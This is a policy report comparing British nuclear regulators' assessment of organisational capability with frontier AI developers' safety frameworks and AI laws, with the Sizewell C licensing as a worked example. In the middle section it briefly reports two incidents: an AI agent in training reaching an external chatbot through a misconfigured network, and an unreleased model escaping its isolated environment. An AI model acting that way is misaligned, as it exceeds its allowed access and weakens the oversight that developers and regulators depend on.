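# How regulators could assess a frontier AI developer's claims about its organisational capability

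## What is an organisational capability claim?

An organisational capability claim is a company's statement that it has the people, resources, structure or working arrangements it needs to keep a hazardous activity safe. Nuclear operators, chemical plants, airlines, banks and hospitals all make such claims, and in some of these industries a regulator must accept them before the company may operate. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make them too. For example, a developer might claim that its safety team is large enough and can stop a release.

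Whether a team is large enough depends on the work it has to do. Someone must have worked out which tests, reviews and investigations each release needs, how long they take, and how many people with the right skills are free when the work arrives. A team of sixty can be too small if forty of them are busy on another project when they are needed. To stop a release, a named person must have the authority to do so, that person must be willing to use it when the launch date is close and a lot of money is at stake, and the engineers who control the launch must follow the decision. A written policy can establish only the first of these conditions.

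British nuclear regulation has a well-developed vocabulary for analysing claims about organisational capability. *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, defines organisational capability as the combination of structure, specialist functions, competence and staff capacity that an organisation needs to conduct "defined activities". Capability in this sense is always tied to a specific activity, such as running a particular plant or testing a particular AI model. If a claim doesn't name the activity, an assessor has nothing to check.

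Interest in the subject comes largely from accidents. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a good practice guide from the UK nuclear industry, includes the fatal fire and explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which followed the transfer of key experts away from the site without enough thought about the consequences. It also includes the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after which investigators concluded that NASA's safety organisation lacked resources and "was not an effective voice" in technical discussions. These explanations were made after the event, and nobody has compiled a matching list of companies that moved their experts and had no accident. The cases therefore show that lost capability can contribute to a disaster, but not how often it does.

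### Four kinds of claim

A developer makes a staffing claim when it says it has enough people. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* sets a standard of an appropriate number of qualified staff to stay in control of the work "under all foreseeable circumstances", for the whole life of the facility. Those circumstances include night shifts, sickness, resignations and emergencies, so a company that can cover its safety work only in a normal week does not meet the standard.

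A competence claim is a claim that those people can do the job. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, describes competence in *Training and competence* as a mix of skills, experience and knowledge that lets someone perform "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". Passing one exam some years ago is therefore weak evidence. The nuclear industry calls someone who meets the standard for a defined role affecting safety a suitably qualified and experienced person, or SQEP. Staffing and competence claims depend on each other. According to ONR, a company first identifies the roles that may affect safety and then the competencies each role needs. Filling a post with someone who lacks those competencies increases the headcount without supporting the claim.

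An intelligent-customer claim is a company's claim that it can recognise when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, and judge whether the result is good enough to accept. The concept rests on a rule in ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) that the company holding the licence has primary responsibility for safety, whoever does the work. That company must therefore keep a core safety capability, meaning the knowledge and staff it needs within its own organisation to remain in control. ONR allows some of those staff to be contractors, provided they have gone through the company's own competence checks and work to its arrangements. If a frontier developer hired a firm to test a model for dangerous capabilities and relied on the results, it would be making an intelligent-customer claim, because someone inside the company would need to be able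 to tell a thorough test from a shallow one.

Management of change is the process by which a company classifies, justifies, controls and reviews a reorganisation or staffing change for its effect on safety. A company making a claim about this process says that it can restructure, cut costs or merge teams in future without losing its current capabilities. This was the issue when British inspectors audited the generator British Energy in 1999. To test such a claim, an assessor needs a starting point. In the UK this is the nuclear baseline, a documented account of the structure, posts and competences that a company says it needs for safety.

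The power to stop a release belongs to more than one of these categories. Knowing when to use it takes competence, but the power also depends on the post's position in the company, which a reorganisation can change even if the written policy stays the same. One example ONR gives inspectors is a company that downgrades its head of safety from the board or executive. The board then loses independent, authoritative advice, even though the post still exists and the same person may still fill it.

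### Licences, and why some regulators assess the organisation

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, usually with conditions the holder must keep meeting. In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains that only a corporate body can hold a licence, that the holder cannot transfer it, and that ONR attaches the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, in practice a standard set of 36. The holder is called the licensee, and a body seeking a licence is called an applicant.

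These rules tie the permission to a particular organisation as well as to a particular plant. A company that takes over the operation of a site must apply for its own licence, even though the reactor is unchanged. ONR can also accept an organisation before accepting the detailed case for what it will build. Under *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR may grant a licence once it is satisfied that the applicant has adequate organisational capability and arrangements to manage safety. The full safety report justifying construction can come later, as long as it arrives before safety-related construction starts.

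The main reason is that the operator controls the hazard all the time, while the regulator only visits. According to ONR's *General inspection guide*, an inspection typically lasts between half a day and a few days, inspectors work by sampling, and the result is "a snapshot in time". ONR's *Planned compliance inspection of licence condition 36 organisational capability* (2020) describes an inspection of Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in north-west England. The duty under inspection covered the whole company, but the inspector concentrated on evidence from one group of fuel storage facilities and left the adequacy of the site-wide arrangements to other inspections.

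A regulator that relies on inspections learns a good deal about the days it visits and the things it checks. On other days, safety depends on whether people in the organisation notice faults, have time to fix them, and are listened to when they object. This is a good argument for assessing the organisation directly, but the regulator can only sample the organisation too. The results are also harder to verify. An inspector can measure whether a pump delivers its rated flow, but one who interviews a dozen managers about their responsibilities forms a judgement that another inspector might not share.

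### Licence Condition 36

The legal duty that states most clearly what a company must be able to show is Licence Condition 36, "Organisational capability", one of the 36 standard conditions on a UK nuclear site licence. It has six clauses, which ONR's *LC 36*, the inspection guide for the condition, reproduces in full. In substance they are:

1. The licensee must provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for the safe operation of the site.
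2. The licensee must make and carry out adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
3. If ONR specifies any part of those arrangements, the licensee must submit that part for approval.
4. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee may not alter it unless ONR approves the alteration.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their safety significance and demand documents that justify the safety of each proposed change. Where appropriate, those documents go to ONR.
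6. If ONR directs the licensee to halt a change, the licensee must halt it, and may restart only with ONR's consent.

Clause 1 covers the staffing claim and, read with the conditions on training and qualified staff, the competence claim as well. ONR's inspectors also look for intelligent-customer capability under clause 1. Clauses 2 to 6 all deal with change, which suggests that the drafters worried more about capable companies eroding their capability than about companies that lacked it from the start.

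The classification in clause 5 decides how much scrutiny a change receives. ONR's illustrative scale has four categories. Category 1 includes the sale or merger of the licensee and the large-scale outsourcing of a function significant for nuclear safety. At the other end, Category 4 includes moving staff on after a project has finished. The category depends on how much harm the change could do if the company planned or executed it badly, so a manager cannot get a merger put in a lower category by promising to handle it well. Managers can still try to split one large change into several small ones, each harmless by itself. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look for it in the company's register of changes.

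Inspectors apply the condition to the whole company, including a corporate headquarters far from any reactor, and to changes on the board. ONR expects to settle most disagreements by discussion and to use its power to halt a change only rarely. The power may still influence what companies propose, but outsiders have few public examples from which to judge how well it works.

### Goal-setting and prescriptive rules

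The condition uses the word "adequate" in clauses 1, 2 and 5 and deliberately leaves it undefined. ONR describes most licence conditions as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting", meaning that the law sets the result and the company must work out how to reach it and justify its answer. A prescriptive rule fixes the answer in advance, for example by setting a minimum number of qualified operators who must be in a control room at all times.

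British nuclear regulation contains both sorts of rule. Licensees must tell ONR about any change of 5% or more in their ownership or control within 10 days of becoming aware of it. A clerk could check compliance using a share register and a calendar. Nobody can check "adequate human resources" that way. The company has to propose and defend its own staffing number, and ONR instructs inspectors to make sure that this baseline demonstrates the right size and structure, without presuming that the existing structure is adequate. A licensee with 400 people in safety roles therefore cannot justify that number by saying it has always had 400.

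One argument for goal-setting is that sites differ. A staffing figure that suits a power reactor would be wasteful at a fuel store and might be dangerously low at a reprocessing plant. The company also knows its plant better than the regulator does, and having to justify its choices makes it harder for the company to rely on the regulator to do its thinking.

However, a goal-setting rule is only as good as the person who judges the justification, and a company can become skilled at writing justifications. The Safety Directors Forum, whose members must comply with the condition, warns that arrangements added for the regulator's benefit encourage a culture concerned with "the appearance rather than spirit of compliance". The paperwork can also grow. 39 Essex Chambers reports that a 2025 government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation criticised safety cases, the documents in which licensees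 argue that their installations are safe, as increasingly long, technical and complex. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, so parts of the British system are now changing.

To set a minimum size for a frontier AI developer's safety team, a regulator would need to know how many staff are enough. There is no long record of AI safety teams of different sizes from which to work this out, so a minimum set today would mostly be a guess. A regulator could sensibly prescribe simpler things, such as a deadline for reporting that a safety team has lost a quarter of its staff. To judge whether the team is big enough, it would probably have to ask the company to make its case and then test that case.

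### Paper, practice and outcome evidence

Testing a case means asking what kind of evidence supports it. ONR inspectors look separately at a company's written arrangements, whether staff carry them out, and whether they work. In this report, the corresponding terms are paper evidence (a procedure exists), practice evidence (people follow it) and outcome evidence (it produced the intended result).

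Suppose a company merges two safety review teams and removes five posts. The paper evidence is a proposal with a risk assessment, a category for the change, and a list of things to finish first, such as training the remaining staff in the leavers' work. For practice evidence, an inspector would check dates and signatures and talk to staff to find out whether the training was complete before the five people left and whether someone qualified authorised the merger. Outcome evidence comes months later, when the inspector can see whether the merged team still finishes its reviews on time and catches the kinds of fault the two old teams caught. The inspectors' checklist in ONR's guide covers all of this, including whether the change met its objectives and whether the company updated its baseline afterwards.

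Paper evidence is the easiest kind to produce and inspect, so assessors tend to have more of it than of any other kind. It proves little on its own. An organisation chart may show every post filled, for example, but ONR says that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient" and that the people in them must realistically be able to deliver what their roles demand.

Outcome evidence is the most convincing kind, except when the outcome is an absence of severe accidents. Such accidents are rare, so a company that has never had one may be capable or lucky, and ten years without one will not always show which. Inspectors therefore watch for results they can observe more readily. ONR's list includes persistent staff shortages, people who spend a long time in a role without reaching the qualified standard, and delays to maintenance. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a national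 shortage of some specialism, which inspectors have to look into before they conclude that the company is unwilling to pay.

### Whether a method transfers

Regulators designed their methods for testing capability claims with power stations, refineries, aircraft, banks and hospitals in mind. Three questions help decide whether a given method would also work on a frontier developer.

- **What evidence does the method need?** Judging a reorganisation under Condition 36, for instance, takes a baseline, a register of changes and access to the staff affected.
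- **Does a frontier developer have that evidence?** It may be missing because nobody has written it down, which a regulator could cure by demanding it. It may also be missing because nobody yet knows the answer, as with the exact skills that a person needs in order to judge whether a new model is safe to release, and no demand for documents will cure that.
- **Does the method survive the developer's pace of change?** For significant changes, ONR's inspectors check that the proposal was ready in time to give ONR 20 working days' notice if it needed to assess the plan. At a nuclear site that may run for sixty years, a month is a small delay. At a company that reshuffles its teams every few weeks, the structure in the proposal could be out of date before the assessor had finished reading it.

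## What do frontier AI developers claim about their organisations, and who can check?

Frontier developers make most of their organisational claims in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is voluntary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May to explain how it intends to meet Californian and European law.

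Most of the text in both covers what models can do, how the company tests them and which safeguards apply. The passages on organisation mainly name officers and committees and set out who approves what. Companies' other regular publications also focus on models. System cards report tests of a particular model. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy lists the required contents, such as threats, test results, safeguards and an overall judgement of risk. The list does not include the staff or structure behind the work, although a catch-all for other material considerations would let the company add them.

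### Authority to approve and to stop

Anthropic's most developed claim is about who has authority over its models. It promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the assessment only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its models' risks with the risks other companies' models already pose.

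An assessor could check in an afternoon whether both approvals came before each release by comparing the dates. Finding out what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree would take longer, because both take part in the final decision and the policy has no rule for breaking a tie. A single case in which the officer refused a release and the refusal stood would be better evidence of the officer's authority than many joint approvals.

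The officer's authority also depends on who controls the company. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the disclosure document that a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trust's approval is a weaker check than it looks. The board also approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so as the policy is worded, the board could ask the trust's opinion and then remove the trust's approval role.

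OpenAI's framework is vaguer about who decides. A model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed", and one whose risk is acceptable "may be approved", but neither sentence specifies who decides. Readers have to consult an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, for more detail. OpenAI's framework is clearer about legal responsibility. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board also oversees the risks. The framework doesn't state whether the Irish directors have the information and staff to challenge a release planned in San Francisco, which a nuclear inspector would want to know.

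OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and reviews safety before a model moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Since the group "may" examine decisions, an assessor should ask which ones it skipped. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, and the group settles disagreements about whether to publish. If OpenAI keeps a log of these proposals, an assessor could see how often staff asked for disclosure and how often the group refused.

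The most precise claim from either company is in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which states that during research a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Anyone with access could check this by timing it.

However, the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop the job. On 20 September, an AI agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a badly configured network. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person started investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. People spent most of that time working out what had happened and what to do, which is the organisational part of the response, and a faster switch would not have shortened it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Such an expensive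 pause is evidence from practice that somebody at the company can stop work, although stopping is easier to defend just after an incident than just before a launch.

### Staff and competence

Neither company's framework says how many people work on safety, how much work they have, or how many posts are vacant. Anthropic's officer must ensure "sufficient resources", a phrase about as open to interpretation as "adequate" in Licence Condition 36. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to produce a staffing figure, whereas a British nuclear licensee has to propose one and defend it to an inspector.

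The closest OpenAI comes to a staffing claim is saying that it has round-the-clock incident response (printed in the framework as "27/7/365"). This is a good claim to test because it implies a rota. An assessor could pick a public holiday, ask who was on duty at 3 a.m., and check whether that person had the training and access to respond to an incident.

A second claim is much less specific. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it. "Resources" could mean people, money or computing power. The description would fit both lending the safety team ten researchers for a fortnight and permanently doubling its size. To tell these apart, an assessor would need figures from before the change and from some months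 after it.

Anthropic publishes one headcount, which is the minimum number of employees who will receive its unredacted Risk Reports. It promises to share them with at least 200, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. A distribution list would prove that the reports were sent, but showing that the practice does any good would require evidence of outcomes, such as a correction made after one of those employees objected.

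Competence gets even less attention. Anthropic assigns its risk assessments to "internal subject matter experts" without saying what makes someone an expert. OpenAI screens its personnel and trains them regularly, but its framework presents this as protection against insider threats. Neither company's document has anything like the nuclear industry's standard for suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEP).

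One exception is a goal Anthropic has set for the point at which AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The company intends to build up its internal red team, whose staff attack its own safeguards, until the team is better at finding ways round them than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting faults. The goal is not evidence of how good the team is now, but it sets a standard that can be measured. An assessor could give both groups the same model and the same fortnight, then count the serious weaknesses each one finds. The result would depend partly on how well the bounty paid, but it would still be more informative than a list of the team's degrees.

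### Outside work and reorganisations

Both companies use outside experts, but neither says much about being an intelligent customer of their work. Such a claim would identify the people at the company who could tell a careful review from a careless one. Anthropic instead lists the qualities it wants in the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, including expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. Its policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic must also arrange an external review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It acknowledges that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and calls its own approach an experiment.

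The company also commissions a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The company says this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can provide paper and practice evidence about the policy but no outcome evidence.

OpenAI's framework states that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts. The word "may" makes consultation optional, so the company could not breach this statement even if it never consulted anyone.

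The framework's section on management of change, "Framework change management", covers only changes to the document itself. It lists who can propose a change and puts the legal department in charge of the process. Important changes go to the board committee and the Irish directors for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could merge two safety teams and cut a third of the posts without changing the document, in which case this process would not apply.

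Anthropic's rules on policy changes have the same limit, but its promise to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer is like a nuclear baseline that lists only one post. Abolishing the post would break the promise, but moving it three levels down the hierarchy, as in ONR's example of the downgraded head of safety, would not. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, or to report any deviation, usually in a later report. A reorganisation that weakened one of those safeguards could come to light this way, months after it happened.

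Neither document names a deputy for a key post, limits how many releases the safety staff can handle at once, or requires anyone to assess how a reorganisation or a wave of resignations affects safety. A safety case would be a natural place for this material. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and its early guidelines cover operational practices and incident investigations as well as technical safeguards.

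### What European regulators can check

Developers have invited much of the outside checking so far. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published investigations of OpenAI's July incident. Mowshowitz reports that, according to the S-1, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, as METR has already done there. These arrangements can produce excellent evidence, but an invited evaluator has no legal right to stay if its questions become awkward for the developer, so a regulator needs powers of its own.

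The EU has the strongest rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of severe, large-scale harm. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes one way to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by some other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information.

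Three measures in the Code deal directly with the organisation:

- **Responsibilities (Measure 8.1).** The company must say who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are adequate.
- **Resources (Measure 8.2).** It must give the people with those responsibilities appropriate resources, which include staff, money, information and computing power.
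- **Risk culture (Measure 8.3).** Staff must be able to challenge decisions about risk openly and have channels for raising concerns. Risk management staff must be independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly.

An appendix to the Code adds that the teams that test models need adequate staff, engineering support and computing power. It recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access to a model before release. This is one of the few figures in the Code that someone without expertise could check. The rest of the language is goal-setting, like Licence Condition 36. ONR's inspectors have detailed guidance and many past cases for deciding what "adequate" means for a fuel store. By contrast, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

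Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act rather than the Code, but signatories have chosen to use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

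The AI Office could therefore write to OpenAI now and ask how many people manage systemic risk, what each of them is responsible for, and why the company thinks that is enough. No other body covered here has such a direct legal route to the staffing claim. The weakness is that the company would answer in writing, with time to polish its answer. The Act also lets officials evaluate the model through a technical interface or the source code, but that power doesn't let them visit the company to read last month's rota and talk to the people on it. The public sees even less, since OpenAI describes its published framework as a summary of the one it keeps for EU purposes.

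### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, makes a developer's own promises enforceable. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover, among other topics, the internal governance practices that put it into effect. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for breaking the framework at $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be about $300 million.

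A company writes its own framework, so the law gives it a reason to promise little. This may help explain why the organisational passages in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators use "may" and "as appropriate" so often. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's more specific promises, such as the 200 readers, therefore bind Anthropic under the California rule only if they also appear in the framework it publishes for California. A company can still break the law by making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

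Under SB 53, the best evidence of what a developer does in practice comes from its staff. Employees in California who assess or manage risk can tell the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. Other employees in California are protected when they report a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An assessor could check whether those updates were sent on time.

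These protections work well for employees who report a broken commitment but poorly for those who report understaffing. Suppose an engineer believes her group has half the people it needs to test the next model properly. If the developer's framework includes no commitment on staffing numbers, she has no breach to report. She would have to argue that the shortage creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which might be difficult to show even if she is right.

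Companies also have to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These reports cover events and hazards, but a regulator could still learn something about organisational capability from them, for instance by noticing that a company took weeks to discover each incident. Companies don't have to explain how their staffing contributed to such delays.

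New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet enforceable as of December 2026. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, with a more detailed framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The department already supervises banks, so the office might eventually examine developers' organisations as well as their documents.

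### Pre-release access and the White House Accord

The US federal government has concentrated on access to models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was withholding the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review covers a company's staff or management.

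The word "voluntary" may overstate how much choice developers have. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system for AI models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much more about organisations. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls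 work and that faults get fixed, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

The text gave no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| Date | What each company has committed to |
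|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members as a committee that checks compliance |

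A company could meet every one of these dates with paper evidence, by renaming an existing group as the monitoring team, signing a contract with an auditor, and publishing a roadmap. The commitments set no date for an auditor to finish an audit, and for the board committee the commitment is only to "aim" to meet. They also don't specify how many people the internal team needs or what those people should be able to do. If the team does its work, though, it will produce a valuable list of the faults it found and the date each one was fixed. An assessor who could see only one document from the arrangement should ask for that list.

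According to Mascellino, the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Companies therefore can't be fined for ignoring it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority either. The companies may still feel they have little choice, given what the Commerce Department did in June. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the Accord itself states that its measures might one day become law.

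### Whether any of these is a licence

| Instrument | Organisational duty | Evidence an outsider can obtain | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Define who is responsible for systemic risk, give them appropriate resources, maintain a healthy risk culture | AI Office: documents, written answers, access to the model. Public: a summary of the framework | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
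| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance; run an anonymous reporting channel | Public: the framework. State: incident reports, summaries of internal risk, whistleblowers' reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, with a more detailed framework | Public: the framework. State: incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
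| US pre-release access | None made public | Federal government: the model, before release | None for refusing a voluntary review; the government has used export controls against models |
| White House Accord | Internal monitoring team, external auditor, board committee | The announced roadmap and whatever else a company chooses to publish | None |

Unlike a British nuclear site licence, none of these instruments licenses the organisation itself. A frontier developer can start training its largest model without anyone outside the company having accepted its staffing, competence or management of change. The European rules come closest because they impose a duty to provide resources, but the AI Office enforces that duty against companies that are already operating.

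The American system of pre-release review may amount in practice to a licence for a model rather than for its developer. After the government cleared a model, the company could dismiss half its safety staff, and the review's published terms would not oblige it to tell anyone. None of the five instruments would require a company that bought a frontier developer to show that it was fit to run one, although British law requires this when a nuclear site changes hands.

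## How does a regulator assess a whole organisation before licensing it?

Sizewell C, a planned two-reactor power station on the Suffolk coast, is a well-documented example of how ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, assesses an organisation before licensing it. The company behind the project, now called Sizewell C Ltd, applied for a licence on 30 June 2020. ONR turned it down once, partly because of a contract between the company's owners, before granting the licence in May 2024.

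ONR's inspectors assessed whether the company could safely do the work it was doing at the time, and whether it had credible plans to grow before the hazard increased. They did not expect a finished organisation, because nuclear construction would need separate permission later. In early 2022, about 250 people were working on the project, mostly on planning, design and early orders. The inspectors qualified most of their favourable findings by saying that something was adequate "for this stage of the project".

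### Ten topics

ONR's specialist report, *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022), covers ten topics and refers to the company by its old name. ONR's *Assessment of a request by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) combines the results with findings on the site, the safety documents and the legal position. The table gives one finding from each of the ten topics.

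| Topic | What inspectors were trying to find out | One thing they found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and assurance | Who controls the company | A holding company controlled key safety policies |
| Organisational development | Whether structure and staffing suit the work, and whether the company controls changes to them | 261 full-time-equivalent staff against a plan of 290 |
| Competence, training and appointments | Whether people in safety roles can do them | Records showed competence in 59% of roles against a target of 85%, and nobody had validated the records |
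| Quality | Whether the management system puts safety first | The company had copied most of the system from Hinkley Point C, a sister project in Somerset |
| Safety culture | Whether leaders and staff treat safety as the priority | Managers ran regular staff surveys, but the culture strategy was new |
| Intelligent customer | Whether the company can specify and judge work it buys | Managers used different rules to decide who needed training |
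| Design authority | Whether a team inside the company understands the design well enough to keep it safe | The team was adequate, but its processes could not support the growth it needed |
| Supply chain | Whether the company can choose and oversee suppliers | Hinkley Point C had admitted weaknesses in dealing with counterfeit parts, which Sizewell C had to avoid copying |
| Organisational learning | Whether lessons reach the people who need them | The company had imported 22,000 records from Hinkley Point C |
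| Independent assurance and advice | Whether anyone inside can challenge management | The head of assurance was also the head of licensing |

The last of these findings, that one person at Sizewell C was head of both licensing and assurance, is more serious than it looks. The head of licensing has to get the company its licence, but the head of assurance has to say so if the company isn't ready for one. The assurance team missed this conflict when it reviewed its own work, although its strategy mentioned it. The company told inspectors that it was looking for a permanent solution. They accepted this and rated their inspection of the topic green.

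### Five layers of scrutiny

Within each topic, inspectors worked through five layers: the company's policies and plans, its resources, its arrangements (the written procedures), how it implemented them, and verification, in which inspectors checked the results for themselves. The evidence moved roughly from documents to practice and outcomes. Intelligent-customer capability was an important topic because groups of contractors will do most of the building, and Sizewell C Ltd has to oversee them.

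The first three layers looked good. The company had a policy with eight standards that closely matched the principles in ONR's guidance. Its nuclear baseline, the list of posts it needs for safety, had about 160 roles, and everyone in those roles had to take an hour-long online course on being an intelligent customer. About 35 posts required a more demanding practitioner course. The company also had 20 written procedures, although six were still waiting to be approved or issued.

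Inspectors interviewed three programme directors about implementation and found that each chose practitioners differently. One gave the role to every senior programme manager on the baseline, another decided by risk and complexity, and the third relied more on engineers from a services company belonging to EDF, the French state-owned utility that was leading the project. Inspectors also interviewed six other staff. Most understood what the role required, but those from the services company weren't entirely clear that their job was to advise and that Sizewell C's managers would decide. Some of the services company's engineers were doing nuclear safety work for the project but weren't on its baseline.

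To verify all this, inspectors attended the first meeting of the group that oversees intelligent-customer work. The year before, they had also observed the three-day practitioner course, which 12 of the expected 14 people attended.

They then looked at the training record, which listed 19 of the 35 practitioner posts as competent. But in the interviews, some people recorded as not having attended the course turned out to have taken it, and could describe what it covered. The company later traced the mismatch to two databases, one of which was missing entries from the other. The known errors made the company look worse than it was, but such a faulty record can't support a favourable conclusion either. The true number might have been higher than 19, but neither ONR nor the company's managers could say by how much until someone checked every entry. Inspectors also noticed that the director responsible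 for the intelligent-customer policy hadn't taken either course.

An inspector exposed the problem with little effort, by asking people what they had learned and comparing their answers with a spreadsheet. An assessor who had read only the spreadsheet would have concluded that nearly half the practitioners were unqualified, but would have found little to worry about in the policy alone.

ONR recorded four shortfalls as a formal regulatory issue with a deadline of 18 March 2022, and agreed to close it three days after that date. The company could fix most of them by writing documents, such as the missing criteria for choosing practitioners. ONR moved the unreliable training data to a separate, lower-level issue. ONR's technical inspectors had met the engineers and seen no sign that they were incompetent. This helps explain why ONR judged the topic adequate even though the company still could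 not prove from its records who was trained.

### Shadow working

From early January 2022, the company ran its management arrangements as if it already held a licence, which ONR calls shadow working, so that it could find their faults and inspectors could watch them in use. Shadow working produces evidence of practice before the licence legally binds the company and, in this case, years before there was any nuclear fuel on the site.

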